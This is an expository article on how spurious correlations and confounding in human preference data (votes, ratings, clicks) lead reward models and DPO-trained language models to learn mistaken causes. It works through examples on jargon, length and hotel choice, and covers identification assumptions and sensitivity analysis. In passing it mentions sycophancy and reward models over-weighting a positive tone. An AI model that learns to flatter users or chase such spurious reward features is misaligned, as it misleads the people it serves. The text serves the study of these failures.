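# Spurious correlation and mistaken causes in the observational data used to align AI systems

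## How records of human behaviour are used to align AI systems

Aligning an AI system means training it to behave as people intend. Nobody has managed to write down what people want from a chatbot, a news feed or a hiring tool in a form that a computer can optimise, so developers train on records of behaviour instead, such as which of two answers somebody picked, which headline drew clicks or which applicants a company hired. These records show which things occur together but don't, by themselves, show what caused what. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the records in which two things occur together although one does not cause the other, and a system trained on those records can learn to act as if it did.

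### From examples to preferences

A large language model is first trained to predict text, but this alone doesn't make it an assistant. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model at this stage is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gives only the name and the dates of office.

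That further training starts with fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages, a method that is now standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first stage's dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

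The next stage uses judgments, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

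P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

This equals σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the result, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

A reward model is a model, usually a language model with a new final layer, that outputs this score. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The formula has no term for why people made those choices. If longer answers win more often, for whatever reason, and nothing else in the text accounts for it, then scoring long answers higher lowers this average. Reward models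 of the InstructGPT type predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The models therefore predicted people's choices nearly as well as people predict one another's, but they could have done so by tracking either the causes of those choices or features correlated with those causes.

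In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty for leaving the original model behind. The quantity to maximise, on average, is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that starting model. The logarithm's average over responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is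 accurate.

Their own contribution was to show that developers can do without the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised problem makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula as above. One can therefore put the log-ratios where the scores stood and fit the language model directly to the pairs, by minimising

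−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest changes where the model ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same pairs and relies on the same assumption about how people choose, so it does not protect against misleading patterns in the pairs.

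Preference training is now one of several stages, which also include training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models supply many of the preference judgments. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments have high noise and low bias, while AI judgments have low noise and high bias. By that rule, AI judgments are the worse choice for avoiding spurious correlations, because averaging over more judgments removes noise but not bias.

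### The word "affordable"

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, imagines the rental company Airbnb using a language model to write titles for holiday listings. In past records, listings with "affordable" in the title got more bookings. Price could explain this, because cheap places attract more bookings and their owners are the ones who use the word. A model fine-tuned on the records may learn that the word itself increases bookings. In Loghmani's example, the model then advertises a luxury riverside property as an "affordable log chalet".

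Suppose a site has 100 cheap listings, 80 of which use the word in their titles, and 100 expensive ones, 10 of which do. In a given week, 60% of the cheap listings and 30% of the expensive ones are booked, and the word has no effect. Of the 90 listings with the word, 51 are booked (57%), compared with 39 of the 110 without it (35%). This gap of more than twenty points arises because the word is more common in cheap listings. Adding the word to all 200 titles, or removing it from all of them, would leave the overall booking rate at 45%.

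Those two calculations differ in whether one observes a value or sets it. Statisticians write P(booking | word) for the share of bookings among titles containing the word, and P(booking | do(word)) for the share one would get by putting the word there. Correlations describe only observed values. A causes B if setting A to another value, without directly changing anything else, would change B or its probability.

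A causal graph shows the difference, using a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the rental example, arrows run from price to the word and from price to bookings, but not from the word to bookings. Price is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. When the site itself decides which titles include the word, price no longer influences the wording, so the arrow from price to the word disappears, and so does the correlation. A mediator lies between the cause and the outcome. Suppose the word made more people open the listing, and more visits led to more bookings. The visits would then be part of how the word affects bookings, and an analyst who held them constant would miss some of that effect.

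In reality, the word probably has some effect, perhaps opposite effects for a hostel and a villa. Comparing listings at similar prices would reveal it if price is the only confounder, but the records alone are usually not enough to establish that.

Like confounding, selection into the data can produce a correlation between two properties when neither affects the other. Imagine 400 chatbot answers, half of them friendly and half correct, with the two properties unrelated, so that each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. Users rate an answer if it is friendly or correct, and close the window if it is neither. The log of rated answers then holds 300 answers, and half of the friendly ones are correct, compared with all of the unfriendly ones. Anyone who studies only the log will conclude that friendly answers are more likely to be wrong.

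Then there is chance. Among a thousand features of text that have nothing to do with people's choices, about fifty will pass a conventional 5% significance test in any one dataset. Collecting more data shrinks chance correlations. It does nothing about confounding or selection, which is why the sheer size of a log is no comfort. (An effect can also run backwards, from the outcome to the supposed cause. That matters less where the text exists before anyone rates it, though a writer may well go back and polish an answer that is collecting votes.)

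The forum post *Problems with learning values from observation* applies the point to a machine that has to learn what people value by watching them. Suppose happiness depends only on the level of an invented brain chemical, and people smile when the level passes a threshold. According to the post, a machine that observes chemical levels, smiles and reports of happiness will wrongly attribute some of the happiness to smiling. This argument works when the chemical is missing from the record or badly measured, but not when happiness is a straight-line function of the chemical and the machine fits that line to accurate measurements, because smiling then explains nothing more. The post draws the awkward conclusion that if a machine needs to intervene to learn people's values, it must be allowed to act before anyone knows that its own values are sound.

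Papers on reward learning call the error causal misidentification or causal confusion. Loghmani treats it as a case of reward misspecification, the broader fault of training towards a signal that only partly reflects the goal. Loghmani also calls it "Causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that optimising a stand-in measure makes it a worse measure of what it stood for. A plainer term is causal misrepresentation, which means treating a correlation in the data as a causal link. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without causing it, like the word in the rental titles, is called a spurious feature.

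### What chance decided and what people decided

Observational data are records of what happened when nobody set the possible cause by design. In experimental data, an investigator set it, usually at random. The label applies to a particular cause rather than a whole dataset, so the same set of votes can be experimental for one question and observational for another. Human feedback is therefore not always experimental, even though somebody designed its collection.

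Paid ratings come closest to an experiment. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The model generated several responses to each prompt by random sampling, and labelers ranked them. The labelers' tastes did not affect which responses they compared, so a preference for one whole response over another is solid evidence about that labeler. But nobody varied the length of a response while holding its content fixed. Whatever leads a model to write a longer response may also lead it to include the fact the labeler was looking for, and a preference for the fact would then look like a preference for length. Labelers also skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, which introduced some selection. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what the prompt writers wanted.

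On other systems, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after the platform's first months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure: a visitor writes a prompt, the platform randomly draws two models to answer it, and the visitor votes before learning their names. The random draw makes the votes experimental evidence of which model people prefer, although the platform changes the odds as models come and go. But prompts and tastes are not randomly assigned to visitors, so the two can be correlated. If programmers ask for code and like terse answers, the votes will favour terse code, and we can't tell from them whether terseness suits code or only suits programmers. Comparing responses to the same prompt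 doesn't solve this, because the Bradley-Terry formula cancels only a bonus common to both responses, and a taste for terseness favours one of them.

Lambert mentions a related open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers. Using separate raters might reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, but it would make long conversations hard to collect, since each turn depends on the one before.

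Many products show the user one response, rather than several to compare, and record feedback only if the user chooses to react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions in a live chatbot. Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper also warns that using this reward model alone would put too much weight on a narrow quality, mainly a positive tone, so a signal that predicts users' reactions accurately can still be a poor one to maximise.

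*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early use of upvotes, in which preference models were trained on public data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Reddit, and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia before being fine-tuned on human feedback. The models then needed less human feedback to reach a given quality. But almost nothing about upvotes is randomised, since writers decide what to post and when, and readers decide what to open and whether to vote. Loghmani points out that an answer posted early may collect more views and hence more votes, whatever its merits. Clicks have the same weakness unless the site runs an A/B test, which shows different versions to different visitors at random. The news site Upworthy ran such tests on its headlines, so its click records provide experimental evidence for comparing whole headlines, but not for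 the effect of any single word in them.

Records of past decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, are entirely observational. No investigator assigned the applicants their schools or previous jobs, and a recruiter may have based a decision on an interview that isn't recorded in the file. The records are also affected by selection, because the company has performance reviews only for the people it hired.

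## When a correlation may be read as a cause

Observational data can show what causes what if certain assumptions about how the data arose are true. Identification means showing that a causal quantity could be computed from the available kind of data under stated assumptions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out what those assumptions are when the data are preference pairs.

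### Choices that nobody made

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the potential outcomes framework for randomised experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin later extended it to observational studies. In the usual illustration, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with a drug and one without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of open problems in the field, uses the statistician Paul Holland's name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

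For preference data, the treatment is everything the person reads, namely a prompt x and two responses y and y′. The outcome is the choice L, which equals 1 if the person picks y and 0 if they pick y′. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses they could be shown, but they will see almost none of these.

A developer wants to know E[L(x; y, y′)], where E is the average over all users. This is the share of users who would pick y if everybody read this prompt and these two responses. A log of past choices instead gives E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], the share who picked y among the people who did read them. Here X, Y and Y′ stand for the prompt and responses a person happened to read. In the rental example, P(booking | do(word)) and P(booking | word) differed in the same way.

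### The assumptions and the proof

Three assumptions together make the two averages equal.

Consistency means that the logged choice is the one this person would make on reading this prompt and pair, so L = L(X; Y, Y′). Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) explain in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* that it requires a clearly defined treatment with no hidden versions, and no effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome. Upvotes can violate consistency because readers who see a running total may follow the crowd. Page layout can also violate it, because if people favour the response on the left, the same pair in the opposite order is a different treatment.

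The assumption of no unobserved confounders means that what people would choose is statistically independent of what they happened to read. The people who read a given prompt and pair of responses must have the same tastes, on average, as the people who didn't.

Overlap means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing, so P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) is greater than 0.

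Write w for the whole treatment (x, y, y′), and W for the treatment that a person happened to get. The proof then takes two steps:

E[L(w)] = E[L(w) | W = w]

= E[L | W = w]

The first step replaces the average over everyone with the average over those who read this prompt and pair. Overlap guarantees that such people exist, and the absence of confounders guarantees that their average matches everyone else's. The second step replaces the potential choice with the recorded one, which consistency allows. The last line contains only quantities that can be calculated from a log.

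If the Bradley-Terry model also holds, then r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of people who would pick y over y′. The choices determine only this difference between the rewards, not the level of either one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the assumption about confounders concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Assigning prompts and responses to people at random makes the assumption true by design, but it is easy to violate when people write their own prompts, as they do in most products.

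### Experts and jargon

Their example is a population of medical experts and untrained users. Experts ask about niche topics, which leads the model to answer in medical jargon, and experts also like jargon more than other people do. Expertise therefore influences both the treatment and the choice.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, 200 of them experts. Some users see a pair with one jargon-filled answer and one plain answer, and the rest see two plain answers. Experts see the jargon-filled answer 90% of the time and, when they see it, prefer it 80% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 10% and 30%.

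| | Users | Saw jargon | Preferred it | Would prefer it if all saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 200 | 180 | 144 | 160 |
| Others | 800 | 80 | 24 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 168 (65%) | 400 (40%) |

Among people who saw jargon, about 65% preferred it, but if everyone had seen it, only 40% would have. In Bradley-Terry terms, jargon has a reward advantage of about +0.6 in the log and −0.4 in the whole population, so the estimate from the log has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. A reward model fitted to this log without information about expertise would favour jargon when most users would rather not have it.

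If the site recorded expertise, the repair is easy. The assumption about confounders then only has to hold among people with the same level of expertise, and the two-step proof works separately for experts and for others. Weighting the two results by each group's share of all users gives

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

The uncorrected 65% is an average of the same two percentages, but wrongly weighted by the shares of experts (69%) and others (31%) among those who saw jargon.

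Overlap now has to hold within each group as well. Here 80 non-experts who saw jargon represent all 800, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If no non-expert had seen jargon, we couldn't have estimated their 30% rate, and the overall figure could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

Even the correct 40% describes neither group well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that differences in taste remain when prompts are random, and that a model trained on average preferences may serve some groups badly. They recommend estimating preferences for each group as well as for the population.

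Without a record of expertise, the site can't separate experts from others among the 260 people who saw jargon, 168 of whom (65%) preferred it. It could use a classifier to guess who the experts are. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of experts and 80% of others correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to what people saw or preferred. Splitting users by the guessed label then lowers the estimate from 65% to 57%, which removes only about a third of the error.

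Real guesses would probably be worse, because the obvious clue to expertise is the prompt's vocabulary, which also leads the model to use jargon. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* that, in linear regression, adjusting for a proxy of this kind can make the estimate more sensitive to any remaining confounding when the proxy is strongly associated with the treatment. Adjustment removes most of the variation in the treatment, so a leftover confounder can account for much of what remains. In their application, smoking has become more closely tied to social class over the years, so recent data on smoking and lung cancer are more sensitive to hidden confounders than older data. Adjusting for a proxy may still be the best option, but an analyst can't assume that it has removed most of the confounding.

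### Features in place of texts

The overlap assumption fails for language if it is taken literally. Most prompts and responses appear in a dataset only once, shown to one person, and a reward model is meant to score responses that nobody has read. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate the result in terms of hidden features of the text.

They split the features into two kinds. Those in z_X depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Those in z_T describe the response in the context of the prompt, such as whether it is correct, how long it is and how formal it sounds. Latent sufficiency is the assumption that the text affects the reward only through these features, so that two responses with the same features, to prompts with the same features, earn the same reward. Latent overlap is the assumption that every combination of the features can occur. Together with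 consistency and no unobserved confounders, these give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z_X = z_X, Z_T = z_T, Z′_T = z′_T]

where z′_T describes the other response. The proof has the same shape as before. Latent sufficiency lets the features replace the texts in the potential choice. Consistency and the absence of confounders carry over from texts to features, and the two steps then go through. An unread response can now borrow the average result of responses that people have read and that share its features.

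Keeping the prompt's features matters because they can change how much a feature of the response is worth, even though any bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing.

Nobody has the full list of features, so a neural network has to learn them from the same data. It can leave out a feature that influences choices or include one that merely accompanies it. When it leaves out a real cause, correlated features appear to have that cause's effect. For example, length can appear to influence choices that are really due to the facts in a longer answer. So randomly assigning whole texts isn't enough to interpret any single feature as a cause. That interpretation also requires latent sufficiency and latent overlap.

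Latent overlap can also be nearly absent without failing outright. Complete answers are seldom short, and questions about work seldom get casual replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse a simple case with two features, in which the differences between the two responses follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which one response is better on one feature and worse on the other is

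1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The two features favor different responses in 50% of pairs when they are uncorrelated and in about 14% when ρ is 0.9. If choices contain no noise, only these pairs show how people trade one feature against the other, because a response that is better on both wins whatever the weights. Experiments confirmed that reward models trained on strongly correlated features do worse once the correlation breaks. As long as ρ is below 1, collecting more data will eventually supply enough of the informative pairs, but it will not solve the problem of an unrecorded confounder.

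### Why more data does not settle it

Suppose a second site also has 1,000 users, but with no relevant differences between them. It shows jargon to a random 26% of users, and every user has the same 65% chance of preferring it. If each user votes once and nobody records expertise, this site should produce the same log as the first, with about 260 people seeing jargon and 168 of them preferring it. Yet if both sites showed jargon to everyone, 65% of users would prefer it at the second site and 40% at the first. No statistical test can distinguish the two sites, because a test uses only the data in the log.

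That is why Cinelli and colleagues describe identifying assumptions as "by their nature untestable". Statisticians can test some consequences of these assumptions in special circumstances, but they cannot in general confirm from a single observational dataset that no confounder is missing. Support for the assumptions has to come from outside knowledge, such as who uses the site and how it chooses what to show them. Without an assumption about the other 740 users, we can conclude from the log only that between 17% and 91% of all users would prefer jargon.

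A larger log does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 1,000 users, the 95% confidence interval around the first site's estimate runs from 59% to 70%. With 100,000 users, it narrows to between 64.0% and 65.2%. The correct figure of 40% lies outside both intervals.

*Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (Ramos, July 2026) shows formally how an unmeasured cause can lead to a false causal conclusion. Suppose the true cause of an outcome is not recorded, but it also influences proxies, variables that are correlated with the outcome without affecting it. An analyst tests each recorded variable for an association with the outcome and, assuming no unmeasured confounding, reads any association as causal. As the analyst records more variables, at least one proxy will eventually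 be among them. As the sample grows, the chance of detecting that proxy's association approaches 100%, and so does the chance of a false causal conclusion.

The proof is short, and Ramos doesn't present it as new identification theory. Much of the conclusion follows from the premise that the analyst reads every association causally. Careful epidemiologists don't do that, but ordinary reward modelling comes close, because nobody has to defend the causal reading before the score becomes a training target.

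Ramos also distinguishes this error from better-known abuses of statistics, such as running many tests and reporting only the ones that worked. Those false findings tend to disappear when somebody repeats the study, but a confounded association is real, so it will probably replicate. In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) gives the example of someone who sees only a car's dashboard and might conclude that the turn indicator makes the steering wheel turn, when the driver's intention causes both. More dashboard recordings would show the same correlation.

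### How strong would the confounder have to be?

An analyst can't rule out a hidden confounder, but can calculate how strong one would have to be to overturn the finding. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, and a famous example concerns smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which they considered implausible.

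Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, generalised the argument. Let RR be the observed risk ratio, meaning how many times as common the outcome is among people with the supposed cause as among people without it. Let a be the largest ratio by which any value of the confounder is more common among people with the supposed cause, and let b be the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome. Then confounding can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

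a × b / (a + b − 1)

To explain away the whole association, this factor must be at least as large as RR. If a and b are equal, each must be at least RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which epidemiologists call the E-value. If they are unequal, the larger one must exceed the E-value.

In one of Ding and VanderWeele's examples, the observed risk ratio is 2.1. A confounder with a = b = 2 could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.33, so the true ratio would still be at least 1.58. Cornfield's condition is the extreme case, in which b grows without limit and the factor approaches a. A gene nine times as common among smokers could therefore explain a ninefold risk only if its effect on cancer were practically unlimited. If the gene's two ratios were equal, each would have to be almost 18.

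The same algebra works for the share of users who prefer jargon, if a compares people who saw jargon with all users. The site observes 65%, and the question is whether a majority of all users would prefer jargon. Reducing 65% to 50% takes a factor of 1.29, for which the threshold is about 1.9. Expertise easily exceeds that threshold in both respects, since experts are 3.5 times as common among those who saw jargon as among all users and 2.7 times as likely as others to prefer it. An analyst who didn't know about the experts could still have calculated the threshold and concluded that the finding was fragile.

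But the analyst can't learn from the formula whether a confounder that strong exists. Ding and VanderWeele are careful about the phrase "without assumptions" in their title. They need no assumptions about the confounder to state how strong it must be to explain away a result, but concluding that real confounding is weaker than that does require an assumption. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, show how easily this judgment goes wrong. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who didn't. The vitamin C group survived for about 210 days on average and the others for about 50. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, hidden factors would have had to add 100 days of life to account for the difference. That looks like a lot, but the comparison didn't account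 for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

The strength of the evidence for a cause depends on how large an association is relative to the biases that are plausible in its setting, so a small association can be better evidence than a large one if the supposed cause arose almost by chance. Zhang and Small give the example of a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years before. It included only crashes for which the driver in the family was not responsible. Of the bereaved, 31% reported persistent low mood, compared with 10% of similar people who had not lost anyone. A hidden difference of 6 percentage points would remove the statistical evidence for an effect, but it is hard to think of one, because being hit by somebody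 else's car is largely bad luck.

Researchers can ground this judgment by comparing the hypothetical confounder with variables in the dataset. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this, along with naming the specific confounders that worry the researchers and reporting the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. A chatbot company could compare the 1.9 above with the corresponding ratios for traits it does record, such as a user's language or country. The comparison helps only if the hidden trait is no more influential than the recorded ones.

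Ding and VanderWeele's formula covers the case where a hidden confounder is wholly responsible for an association, if the true risk ratio is set to 1. Ramos's objection that sensitivity analyses assume there is no such confounder therefore doesn't apply to it. A better objection is that the formula deals only with confounding. Selection into the data and measurement error can also create false findings, and Cinelli and colleagues list handling such biases together as an open problem. They add that few applied researchers use sensitivity analysis, despite wide agreement that they should.

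### Data from several places

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient for identification but not necessary. Weaker conditions may be enough, particularly when the data come from several environments, such as different websites, countries or groups of labelers.

For example, suppose experts make up 5%, 20% and 50% of users at three sites like the first one above, and nobody records expertise. The sites show jargon to 14%, 26% and 50% of their users, and among those who see it, 46%, 65% and 75% prefer it. Jargon is therefore more popular among those who see it at the sites that show it to more of their users. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if no hidden trait linked what people see to what they like, and if how often each site showed jargon was unrelated to its users' tastes.

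*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) proves a general version. It assumes that the processes that generate the data vary independently of each other across environments. The test checks whether one person's treatment helps to predict the outcome of another person in the same environment, after accounting for the second person's treatment and both people's recorded traits. Under the paper's assumptions, it does so if and only if there is hidden confounding. In the example it does. If many other users of a site saw jargon, the site probably has many experts, so a given user who saw jargon is more likely to be an expert and to like it.

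Hidden confounders can sometimes be tested for, then, but the test relies on an assumption of its own. A site whose users love jargon might set its chatbot to use more of it with everybody. The same pattern across sites would then appear even if, within each site, jargon reached users at random. Karlsson and Krijthe's 2025 paper, which develops a more practical test, makes clear that a positive result shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because if all the sites had the same share of experts, there would be no variation between them for the test to detect. Detecting a confounder also doesn't correct for it, so the 40% can't be calculated from the three sites' logs even though they reveal that something is wrong.

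Instrumental variables replace the assumption about confounders with a different one. Such a variable changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Chatbot Arena's random choice of models meets only two of these conditions for measuring the effect of jargon on votes. Some models use more jargon than others, and visitors' tastes don't influence the choice. But the choice doesn't affect votes through jargon alone, because models also differ in accuracy, length and tone, which also affect votes.

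A randomised experiment can also be used to check a log. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a test for unmeasured confounders that combines a randomised trial with observational data, and treats a non-significant result as grounds to assume there are none. How reasonable that is depends on the size of the trial. Showing jargon to 500 randomly chosen users would easily detect the gap between 65% and 40%, but would probably miss a bias of two percentage points.

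## How training turns a correlation into behaviour

A reward model gives weight to any feature that helps it predict people's choices, and the next stage of training acts on that weight.

### The false weight in a linear reward

Take two responses to one prompt, in random order. Let q be the difference between them in correctness and s the difference in length. Suppose the true difference in reward is a × q, so length has no effect, and suppose the learner can measure length but not correctness. It predicts the difference in reward as w × s and picks the w that minimises the average squared error,

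E[(aq − ws)²]

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that E[s(aq − ws)] = 0. Both differences average zero because the order is random, so these averages of products are variances and covariances, and

w = a × Cov(s, q) / Var(s)

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If both differences have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and *a* is 1, then length gets a weight of 0.6. The fitting is working correctly, because length accounts for 36% of the variation in reward and a learner that did not use it would predict worse.

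A learner that also sees correctness gives it the full weight a, and gives length none. Most real cases lie somewhere in between, because a model can judge correctness only roughly. Suppose it sees q plus a random error with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between length and correctness. The weight on length is then

w = aρv / (1 − ρ² + v)

When ρ is 0.6 and the error has the same variance as correctness (v = 1), the model gives length a weight of 0.37 and measured correctness a weight of 0.39, so it relies on them almost equally. Cutting v to 0.1 lowers the weight on length to 0.08. Reward models learn from choices instead of scores, so their weights differ, but they rely on length for the same reason.

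### How DPO picks up a spurious feature

DPO has the same weakness. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for a log-linear policy, a model in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training every pair counts equally, so the first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much chosen responses exceed rejected ones on that feature, on average. If chosen responses are longer on average, the first update increases the weight on length.

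Whether it keeps that weight depends on where training settles. With one true feature c and one spurious feature s, let μ_c and μ_s be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers on each. Let σ_cc, σ_ss and σ_cs be the averages of the squared differences in c, the squared differences in s, and the product of the two. While differences in reward stay small, the reward weight on the spurious feature ends up at

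w_s = 2(σ_cc μ_s − σ_cs μ_c) / (σ_cc σ_ss − σ_cs²)

A spurious feature can have an effect in two ways, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) restates. Winners may carry the feature more often than losers (μ_s is not zero), or the feature may correlate with one that matters and gain some of its predictive power (σ_cs is not zero).

To see the effect of the minus sign in the formula, suppose σ_cc and σ_ss are 1, σ_cs is 0.6, and winners score 0.3 higher than losers on correctness. The weights then depend on how much longer the winners are.

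| Average excess length of winners | Weight on length | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | +0.22 | 0.47 |

Correct answers tend to be longer in this data, so winners should be 0.18 longer than losers even if nobody cared about length. If they are 0.25 longer, correctness doesn't explain the whole difference, and training rewards length to account for the rest. If winners are no longer than losers, training penalises length, because something seems to have cancelled the expected difference. Training can therefore wrongly penalise a feature, as well as wrongly reward it, because it correlates with one that people do value.

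The middle row is an exception to the theorem in the May paper, which states that the spurious weight is "generically" not zero, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. They cancel in an important case, when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and use only true features that the learner also sees. Weights equal to the raters' own then reproduce every choice probability, and no other weights fit better, so the spurious weight is zero. The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents the theorem to a wider audience, omits this exception when it concludes that spurious weights persist even with correct labels and unlimited data.

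In practice, the exception can fail to hold for several reasons. A true feature may be missing or badly measured, or the spurious feature may sway the raters. Training may also stop early or penalise large weights, and such a penalty is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one. In one of the May paper's simulations, the raters used only true features, but the spurious weight overshot its predicted value, then drifted down, and was still too high when training ended.

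### Why more comparisons do not help

The formula for w_s contains only averages over the whole distribution of pairs, so a larger sample of the same kind leads to the same wrong answer, as with the votes on jargon. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part due to limited data and a part due to the change in conditions, and more data reduces only the first.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test on a small neural network whose training labels depended on a hidden quality score. When the correlation between the spurious features and quality was reversed, the network picked the better option about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

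They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it.

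Both tests are harsh because the true features were hard to use, even though the labels were correct. In the network test, the true features were very noisy, while one shortcut feature matched the hidden score almost exactly. In the hotel test, the model had to work out quality from several facts in a text, although the size of the lobby alone was nearly enough. Both tests are extreme forms of the measurement problem in the linear example. Moya and colleagues say that their mechanism still needs testing on natural preference data. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

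A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation lasts. If long hotel reviews always went with good hotels, a model that relied on length would choose well. To first order, the harm depends on the spurious weight multiplied by the change in how much more of the feature winners have than losers.

The log-linear assumption lets training change how much each feature counts but not what the features are. Real fine-tuning might also change how a network represents a feature, what it treats as true, or which of several characters it imitates. The forum post acknowledges this but argues that brief fine-tuning may mostly reweight existing features, since that is probably the easiest way to lower the loss. The closed formula also assumes small differences in reward, because it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. The error is less than 0.02 for reward differences up to 1 but reaches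 0.12 at 2, so the predicted size of the weight is reliable only when the options have fairly similar rewards. The two tests above fall outside these assumptions and still show the same pattern, which is some reason to think that the mechanism does not depend on those assumptions.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

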